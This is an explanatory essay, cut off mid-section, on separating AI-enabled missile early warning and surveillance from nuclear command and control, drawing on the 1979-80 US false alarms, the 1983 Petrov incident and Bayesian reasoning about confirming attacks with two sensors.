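# Separating AI-Enabled Early Warning and Surveillance from Nuclear Command and Control

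## What early warning, surveillance and nuclear command are, and what separating them means

Early warning means the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect missile launches and assess whether an attack is under way. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the wider collection and analysis of information about an adversary's forces and activities. Both provide information to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning, decide and send orders to nuclear forces. As militaries bring artificial intelligence into warning and ISR, many analysts want barriers that would stop an error in AI-processed information from leading to a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Separation" is the general name for these barriers, which range from a ban on any connection between warning software and a launch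 system to a rule about how many kinds of sensor must agree before a general shows a president a strike option.

Outsiders can describe the American system in the most detail. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without an overall design. The system has to meet two conflicting requirements, that a valid presidential order always gets through and that no weapon ever goes off without one. Only the president can give that order. In India and Pakistan, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, authority lies with bodies that their prime ministers lead.

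### From a missile launch to a launch order

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, reconstructed the American launch decision minute by minute in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019). He used the classic scenario, in which Russian intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are about half an hour from hitting the United States. His figures are approximate, and much of the procedure is secret.

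About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plumes. They send the data to ground stations, which pass it to several command centres at once. The main centres are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which watches for air and missile attack on the United States and Canada; Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By minute four, the warning crews at NORAD and STRATCOM have to report how confident they are that nuclear missiles threaten North America. According to Blair, they can report no, medium or high confidence.

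A medium or high rating leads to a telephone or video conference, and in Blair's account the president hears of the threat between minutes four and nine. For *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, about who joins the conference and when. Advisers first try to confirm what is happening from the sensor data and any available intelligence. More senior people then join, and the president joins last, if at all. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably skip these steps and bring in the president immediately.

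At around minute nine or ten, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options. Ground radars at five sites, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, have a range of about 3,000 miles, and on Blair's timeline they detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes ten and fifteen. Their tracks let the crews confirm the attack and refine the estimate of where the warheads will land. The radars also meet the requirement of dual phenomenology, which is to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles.

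On the public evidence, the rule that two kinds of sensor must agree on an attack binds the officers who assess it but not the president. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress requested, describes three checks against a false alarm: analysts weigh the data against the international situation, two kinds of sensor have to agree, and a conference compares several independent sources. Saltini and colleagues go further, writing that no alert goes out until two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. That is hard to reconcile with Blair's timeline, in which the president may be hearing strike options before the first radar data arrive, unless "alert" means the formal assessment rather than the first phone call. Knight-Boyle accepts that a president could order a launch before the ground systems had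 added anything.

The president has until roughly minute 17 to decide. If the talk turns to nuclear strikes, the emergency conference becomes a "nuclear decision conference", run by a senior duty officer at the Pentagon command centre. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a book of preplanned strike options. The president can pick one of them, ask for something else or wait. To give an order, the president proves their identity with a code on a plastic card. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and could transmit it within a minute. Launch crews compare the message's codes with codes from their own safes, and the ICBMs, which can't be recalled in flight, leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads detonate between minutes 27 and 30.

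### Launch on warning

Launch on warning puts that last stretch under time pressure. It means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, calls it "launch under attack", another common name. The option matters mostly for ICBMs, because they sit in silos and cannot move out of the way. A submarine on patrol can stay hidden and strike back later, and bombers can leave their bases if they get enough notice.

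In Blair's reconstruction, about ten minutes pass between the president's order and the departure of the last ICBM. If the incoming missiles take 27 to 30 minutes to arrive, the president has to give the order by about minute 17 to 20 for that last ICBM to leave before impact. In the slower case, the president joins at minute nine and then has to listen to a briefing. Estimates of the time left vary with what they count. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair's timeline leaves about seven minutes after the briefing, and Lewis puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in half the time, in which case the order would have to come at around minute five, just after the warning crews had given their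 first rating.

The US has been able to carry out a launch order quickly for half a century. In a 1975 report from the RAND research institute, collected by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman ICBMs reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decides. On Blair's timeline, roughly the first ten minutes are spent detecting the launch, judging whether the attack is real and telling the right people. Processing warning data faster could leave the president more time to think, which is one reason it appeals to the military.

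Chambers and colleagues object to the picture of a president forced to decide within minutes. They point out that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, because enough submarines would survive to retaliate. They describe a nuclear response as a possible outcome of the conference, not the presumed one. They argue that only a massive counterforce attack, aimed at US nuclear forces and their command, would press a president to fire the ICBMs in minutes, and they think such an attack is extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option of launching on warning, because an attacker who cannot count on destroying the ICBMs in their silos has less reason to try. Critics want to give up the option because a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information.

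Both sides can be right about the present system. The United States does not need launch on warning in order to retaliate, but it keeps missiles, codes and conference procedures ready for it, so everyone who handles a warning must work to a deadline. Chambers and colleagues accept that having less time makes it harder to draw on varied sources, so the evidence is likely to be thinnest when the decision is most urgent.

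### Tactical and strategic warning

Blair's timeline covers only tactical warning, which is notice that an attack has begun, usually from sensors that detect missiles in flight. Strategic warning is notice, hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack, and it usually comes from intelligence. But Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found "surprisingly little consensus" among US intelligence agencies about how to define and describe warning. Saltini and colleagues apply "strategic warning" to the missile-detection network, while Chambers and colleagues call the earlier, intelligence-based kind "pre-tactical".

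Strategic warning reaches leaders by a slower route. A satellite might photograph unusual activity at a submarine base, or a listening station might record a change in military radio traffic. Analysts compare the new information with the adversary's normal behaviour, write an assessment and debate it with other analysts before a version of it goes into a briefing. During the Cold War, watch cells learned what was normal by following the routine behaviour of Soviet nuclear forces every day. Chambers and colleagues write that this practice has declined. Even so, the Pentagon's definition of NC3 covers this kind of information. Cortino and Murphy list sensor data, commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources as inputs to "situation monitoring", one of the system's five functions.

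An intelligence report shapes what people expect when the thirty-minute clock starts, although it does not start the clock itself. The analysts who judge whether an alarm is genuine consider the international situation, and Knight-Boyle lists supporting intelligence and an existing crisis among the factors that make a call to the president more likely. This is sensible, since an alarm on a quiet day is probably a fault, but it also means that an error in ISR can do harm without affecting any missile-warning sensor.

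How likely an attack is after an alarm depends on how likely it was thought to be beforehand. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor readings that trigger an alarm are a thousand times more likely during an attack than at other times. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by a thousand. If the officers on duty had put the chance at one in a million, it rises to about one in a thousand, and they look for a broken component. If weeks of worrying intelligence had already convinced them that the chance was one in a thousand, the same readings raise it to about one in two.

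### What AI can do along both routes

Much of this work is already automated. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes a "first wave" of AI that militaries have used in nuclear operations for decades. Human experts write if-then rules, and the program follows them. The same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace the reason for it. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), missile-warning systems use such rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. These programs work well in predictable settings but often badly in situations their programmers did not foresee.

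In machine learning, a program derives patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple computing units, has made programs much better at recognising objects in images and signatures in radio or sound signals, but its reasoning is harder to inspect. Horowitz and colleagues also note that an adversary can attack it by crafting an input that the network misreads with high confidence, or by tampering with the data from which it learns. Large language models apply machine learning to text. They can read and write reports, and newer "agentic" versions can plan and carry out tasks with many steps. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious governments were unlikely to be early adopters of machine learning in nuclear operations. By 2025, according to Saltini and colleagues, the commander of STRATCOM was calling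 AI central to the modernisation of NC3.

| Task | Where it comes in | Older, rule-based form | Newer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and classifying signals | Missile warning; ISR imagery and intercepts | An alert when heat or trajectory passes a preset threshold | Neural networks that learn to recognise launches, vehicles or unusual activity |
| Fusing data | Attack assessment; the general picture of a crisis | Fixed procedures that match a satellite detection to a radar track | Machine learning that combines many unlike sources |
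| Summarising reports | ISR; briefings for leaders | Mostly human work | Language models that condense and translate documents |
| Predicting an adversary's moves | Strategic warning | Trajectory formulas for missiles; expert systems and simulations for behaviour | Machine learning forecasts; language models that generate scenarios |
| Recommending options | The conference and military planning | Software that retrieves preplanned options and their consequences | Systems that draft and rank new options as events unfold |

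These jobs fail in different ways. If software mistakes a cloud for a missile plume, radar can show the mistake a few minutes later. A leader who receives a software prediction that an adversary will attack next week may act on it before there is anything to check it against. Omissions in software-written summaries are harder to notice, because the reader cannot see what was left out.

AI also has benefits. Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false positives by combining data from different types of sensor, and to confirm real threats faster. Horowitz and colleagues think that well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time in a crisis. They also warn that a badly designed system could keep users from seeing how it reached an answer, and so encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

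### Four forms of separation

A state cannot completely separate early warning from nuclear command if it wants its leaders to know whether an attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists the warning radars, the infrared satellites and the attack-assessment system as elements of NC3, and Cortino and Murphy treat early warning as one of the four main subsystems of NC3. Without early warning to inform the decision, a president would have to choose without knowing whether an attack was coming, or wait for the explosions. Equipment is also shared across missions. Some warning radars serve missile defence too, and Saltini and colleagues cite a finding by congressional auditors that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. The dispute is therefore over which links between early warning and nuclear command to cut, slow or check.

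The narrowest form of separation is "no control link", which means that warning software has no technical means of releasing or sending a launch order. In the sequence Blair describes, people already act at several points between the sensor and the missile: the president must decide and prove his or her identity, the Pentagon command centre must format the order, and the crews must authenticate it. This rule would keep software out of those roles. It would not change the content of the warning, so a president could still give a valid order based on a false report.

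"Separate networks" means NC3 does not share data systems or software with conventional ISR and command networks. The rule is a response to entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, networks or bases, so that events in one domain affect the other. With separate networks, a corrupted feed or faulty program in a conventional headquarters would have no direct electronic path into nuclear warning systems, although an officer could still report by phone what a conventional system had shown.

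Under a "provenance rule", officials label an AI-derived assessment as such and trace it to raw data before using it to assess an attack. For example, if an image-recognition program found that mobile missile launchers had left their garrison, officials would label the finding as AI-derived, and an analyst would have to look at the photographs before anyone used it to judge an alarm. Tracing matters most after data have been fused and summarised, because three reports that seem to support one another may all be based on the same picture.

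Under a "two-source rule", nobody may present a leader with a launch option based on a single-source input, meaning a warning or assessment that rests on one sensor, one data stream or one model, however many reports repeat it. The rule resembles the existing American practice of dual phenomenology but applies at a different moment, when strike options reach the president. On Blair's timeline, it would delay the STRATCOM commander's briefing until the radars had confirmed the attack, between minutes ten and fifteen. In the slowest case, the president would have about two minutes left to launch the ICBMs before impact. If one AI model processes both the satellite and radar data, a fault in the model can make both wrong together, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The two-source rule would therefore count agreement between those two sensors as one source.

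## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In November 1979 and June 1980, screens in American command posts showed Soviet missile attacks that no satellite or radar had detected. The sensors were working normally. The faults were in the computers and communication lines between the sensors and the commanders, which is also where AI tools for combining and summarising warning data would operate. Congress investigated the alarms, and the government has since declassified many of the officials' memos from the time.

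*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes four command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, its backup in Maryland, NORAD, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and ICBMs. The infrared satellites and the newest coastal radar, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data directly to all four. The other sensors, including the northern radars that watched for ICBMs, reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed the results on.

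### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live missile-warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, while the National Security Archive puts the total on the warning screens at 1,400. NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated. They began the procedure for a mass raid, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency conference.

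Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the warning conflicted with their direct lines from the satellites and radars, which were working and showed no launches. In Brown's account, the conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the first test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

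According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also moved. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that ICBM crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he had reason to be reassuring. One White House official complained that Brown's memo made it impossible to work out what had happened, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Carter wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

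Nobody established exactly how the test data reached the live system. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing software on its main computers when the simulated attack somehow got onto the regular display. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but didn't get one for lack of money. Four months after the false alarm, its commander, Hartinger, still could not say whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

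Smith writes in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from an American space base, that the test imitated launch messages from both radars and satellites. The article is unreliable on another point, since it says the command centres notified the president. The content of the test matters for separation because, if Smith is right about the messages, an officer who looked only at NORAD's processed display would have seen both radars and satellites reporting an attack.

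### The chip that turned zeros into twos

The next fault appeared on 28 May 1980. For six seconds, a screen at SAC displayed 2,020 missiles and one at the backup command centre displayed 9,000, according to Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Nobody took any alert action, but NORAD began to investigate.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen then cleared temporarily, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. At minute six SAC's display showed 2,020 ICBMs, and at minute twelve the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, the lowest of the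 three conference levels. Soon afterwards the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs and indicated that all of them had landed.

By then, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts were convinced the data were wrong. The Pentagon officer raised the meeting to a threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But a conference at that level required the Pacific Command to prepare its own airborne command post for take-off. The plane left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended at minute 32, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

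Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may have come close to waking the president that night. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, later defense secretary, cited by the National Security Archive, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive placed the story in November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits a call at three in the morning.

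On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error, and succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six and the backup centre's showed 2,020. A software patch failed to catch the fault in time, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

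Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent filler messages so that the recipients could check that the line was open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, at random and differently for each recipient. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they took their data by another route, and NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages. The diagnosis was probably right, but Brown later told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests.

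### Why the officers did not believe the screens

Hart and Goldwater report that officers rejected the June data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different things. According to the Department of Defense memo, the lack of detections was easy to notice because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. A duty officer could see 200 missiles displayed next to sensor readings that showed no detections.

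The November scenario was harder to recognise as false than the crude June fault because someone had designed it to resemble an attack. An error in an AI fusion system or a language model's summary would probably look more like November's, since such software is built to produce one coherent account, and every command post that used it would receive the same one. Two of the three grounds for doubt would then be gone. The third, that the sensors showed no attack, would remain only for officers who could still see the sensor data separately. Even in 1980 that access was partial, because SAC could check an ICBM warning against the satellites but saw the northern radars only through NORAD.

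Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people judged the data at every step and many more orders were needed between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, a State Department memo (Bartholomew 1980), compared the computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in a decision to retaliate. As this comparison implies, "no control link" was already in force. Bomber crews still responded to the false data because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of an attack.

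GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, found that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have had worse consequences during a political crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. His point about tests is hard to dismiss, because the officers relied on the sensors showing no launches, and a test launch at the wrong moment would have shown up on them.

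### How often the system raised an alarm

False indications were routine. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up heat from other sources, and officers met to determine what the satellites had detected. The table gives the counts from Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
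| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to about twelve, and conferences on possible threats rose from one or two a week to between two and three a week. Some routine conferences were held only because a sensor's position or settings had changed. GAO counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, the alarm did not reach that level.

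Two of the four threat assessment conferences were caused by the test data and the chip, not by sensors, and the other two began when sensors detected real objects. In October 1979 a radar tracked a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, which was misidentified as a missile. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands for training, and the projected landing area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*).

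These numbers support the case for better software. A program that could tell a rocket plume from other heat sources more reliably would spare officers many of their conferences. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. But better classification would not have prevented the November or June alarms, because neither resulted from a failure to classify signals correctly.

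### Repairs

After the November alarm, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Test data still entered the live system as real on 5 and 6 March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real, and on the second an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Staff caught both errors immediately, helped on the second day by 72 hours' notice of the test. The lasting remedy was a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, where NORAD could develop and test software away from the live system.

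After the June alarms, NORAD added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data used to produce it, and a display of what the other command posts were receiving. It also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski told Carter of a permanent secure telephone link between the centres that officers could use to overrule a false display quickly. Some of these repairs added automation, and a simple automatic comparison would have caught the faulty chip's output before it left NORAD.

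SAC also changed its rule for alerting bomber crews. Under most conditions, its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) describes SAC as waiting for either NORAD's confidence in the warning or direct sensor data. This resembles a two-source rule for starting bomber engines, though it does not require two kinds of sensor.

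Hart and Goldwater also considered whether SAC should take over the whole warning mission. They advised against making one command responsible for both deciding whether the country was under attack and responding, because the two jobs would demand different judgements under extreme pressure. They admitted that the question had received little formal study. Five years later, GAO found that false events had not stopped and that the command centres' computers still did not process data identically.

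### Two kinds of sensor

Dual phenomenology became possible when the United States added satellites to its radars. In the early 1960s it relied on large northern radars that gave about 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. In October 1960 the radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which produced a report of a missile attack. At the end of the decade the Pentagon was preparing to deploy infrared satellites, which could detect launches directly and give 25 to 30 minutes' warning. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater described the cross-check between radars and satellites as a long-standing and fundamental part of the system's design.

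The check works because the two kinds of sensor make different mistakes. A satellite compares the heat it detects with that of earlier Soviet launches, so other hot or bright things in the atmosphere or on the ground can mislead it. A radar times the echo of radio waves from solid objects, so it can mistake objects such as the moon or a falling rocket stage for missiles. The moon has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect, and a patch of bright heat gives a radar no echo moving along a missile's path. Both sensors would report the same false attack only if two unrelated errors happened at the same time and matched.

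Two sensors of the same kind give weaker protection against false alarms than two of different kinds. During the October 1979 alarm, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo partly about the American nuclear war plan, describes listening on the phone and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer did not call a higher-level conference because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The second radar was a useful check for a fault in the first, but both could have misread the same piece of debris.

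Some present-day weapons may be detectable by only one kind of sensor for much of their flight. Satellites can see the rocket launch of a hypersonic glide vehicle, but the vehicle then flies far lower than a ballistic missile, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radars until late. Satellites could also detect the launch heat of a weapon that goes into orbit and approaches from the south, but radars that face north would miss it. Cruise missiles, by contrast, have small engines that are hard to see from space, so a radar may provide the only warning, and only at short range.

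A missile launched from a submarine near the coast can also leave a gap, because its flight is so short that leaders may have to decide before radar confirms the launch. Hart and Goldwater noted that such missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors, which would leave officers with less to check later warnings against. In each of these cases, a strict two-source rule would make leaders wait for evidence that might come too late or not at all, but relaxing it would leave them dependent on a single kind of sensor, as Soviet officers were during their 1983 satellite alarm.

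## The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 and the danger of a single source

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The data came from Oko ("Eye"), the Soviet Union's first early-warning satellites. There had been no launches, and a satellite had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors.

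All five reports came from one satellite system and one program that interpreted its data, so they amounted to a single source. American officers in 1979 and 1980 could check a false display against sensors that showed nothing, but Petrov had less evidence to check the reports against. Soviet planners also wanted dual phenomenology from satellites and radars, but according to Podvig (1994), the country never completed its radar network and so relied more heavily on the satellites.

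### Why sunlight looked like a launch

American warning satellites look down on the whole face of the Earth, but Soviet designers had theirs look at its edge. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out there against black space. The grazing angle also weakens sunlight reflected from clouds and snow, which an infrared sensor can mistake for a rocket plume, because the light crosses a long stretch of atmosphere that absorbs much of it. The satellites flew long elliptical orbits that took them high over northern Europe to get this view of the American missile fields.

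*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the sun that night. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up. A straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American ICBM field, would have continued to the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox this alignment could make high clouds act like mirrors and send a far brighter beam to the sensor. High clouds also had less air above them to absorb the light. The viewing angle meant to suppress reflected sunlight therefore made it much stronger, and the computer counted another launch each time another cloud caught the sun.

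Forden and his co-authors admit that the clouds over Montana are an inference. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet investigation reportedly blamed the software for misprocessing the signal in difficult lighting. The two explanations are compatible, since the reflections supplied the bright points and the program classified them as missiles.

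### What Petrov knew and did

Petrov described the night in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". After the fifth report, the message changed to "missile strike". His instructions were to base his decision on the computer's readings, and the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

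Oko also sent operators a visual picture, and in Podvig's account it did not confirm the launches. But Chatham House, a London research institute, writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The absence of missiles in the picture would be evidence against an attack only if the view was clear. Ground radars could not settle the question in the first minutes either, because they could detect warheads only once these had risen above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact.

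According to Chatham House, Petrov also checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and his co-authors, in which the satellites took turns watching the United States. If the readings did match, they added little evidence of an attack, because the satellites carried the same sensors, looked from similar angles and sent their data to the same software.

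Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. He had learned to expect a massive American attack and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. The system was new and had a poor record. Only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). Chatham House reports that Petrov had also spent weeks debugging the main computer. He told the BBC that the alert itself seemed too perfect, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that was possible in the conditions. He still put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. He phoned the duty officer at army headquarters to report a malfunction, and 23 minutes later nothing had exploded.

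Accounts disagree about whether Petrov kept the warning from his superiors. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, then later describes the phone call. Forden also writes that he refused to pass the alert on. But Podvig concludes that the computer's alarm probably went automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. Forden and colleagues had already thought this possible, because Petrov's later account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for information. If so, his superiors already had the warning, and he added a human judgement to it.

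### What stood between Petrov and a launch order

Petrov ran the satellite command centre. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and the political leadership was above them. According to Podvig, if the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have arranged a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would have sent a "preliminary command" to make it possible to transmit a launch order, which the weapons physically could not carry out in peacetime. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before leaders could order a launch.

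Podvig therefore thinks that the story of one man preventing a nuclear war is exaggerated. In an earlier post for his Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he argued that the higher command centres would have recognised the alarm as false and that it could at worst have led to a preliminary command. He also praised Petrov's courage in contradicting the computer, since the satellites' designers were especially proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

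Others see a greater danger. Forden suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the glint had produced hundreds of false reports instead of five. So many reports would also have removed Petrov's best reason for doubt. The BBC writes that Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the main option in Soviet doctrine as "the counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike", but adds that leaders would decide to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear strike. Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed launch on warning but considers it a very risky choice for a country whose radars gave so little time.

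Podvig's account is the most detailed, and it suggests that war was unlikely that night. But it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, because almost no documents on Soviet accidents are available. A preliminary command would also have been a serious step, because it would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Russia may no longer wait for explosions. Its 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch, though Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker guessing.

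Other Soviet false alarms reached the highest levels of command. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated data showed a missile attack from China, and every higher command centre received the alarm. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 operators used the trajectory of an American missile for calibration, and a computer treated it as real.

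### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack in a given hour before any alarm, $d$ the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and $f$ the chance that it gives a false alarm when there is none. Then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The numerator is the chance of a real attack that sets off the alarm. The denominator adds the chance of a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any hour is one in a million, that the sensor detects 99% of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about every 14 months. Nobody outside the military knows the sensor's true rates, and the true chance of an attack is unknown.

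$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.99}{0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.999999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.0098$$

After a single alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 1%. In 100 million hours there would be 100 real attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. So 99 of roughly 10,099 alarms would be real.

Petrov's point about the number of missiles lowers $d$. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, while nearly all false alarms look that small. Changing $d$ from 0.99 to 0.01 cuts the chance of attack from 1% to about 0.01%.

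Suppose a second sensor has the same figures and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The probability that both detect a real attack is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. The probability that both give a false alarm in the same hour is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million.

$$\frac{0.000001 \times 0.9801}{0.000001 \times 0.9801 + 0.999999 \times 0.00000001} \approx 0.99$$

When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is about 99%. In the same 100 million hours, both would raise an alarm during 98 real attacks and once when there was no attack.

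A second sensor that detects nothing also provides evidence, as long as it should have seen an attack by then. With these figures, if one sensor raises an alarm and the other detects nothing, the chance of an attack is about one in 10,000, because the second sensor would miss only 1% of real attacks. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large Norwegian research rocket whose path resembled that of an American submarine missile. Forden argues that the warning satellites must have shown President Yeltsin that no massive attack was under way. Yeltsin stated that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal for consulting his commanders, though Podvig doubts it. Whether or not he used it, the lack of a satellite alarm was evidence against a large attack from the American missile fields, though not against a single missile from a submarine.

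### When two sensors share a fault

The 99% figure holds only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that affects both, shared faults cause both to give a false alarm with probability 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001. The remaining false alarms coincide by chance with probability 0.00009 × 0.00009, which is small enough to ignore.

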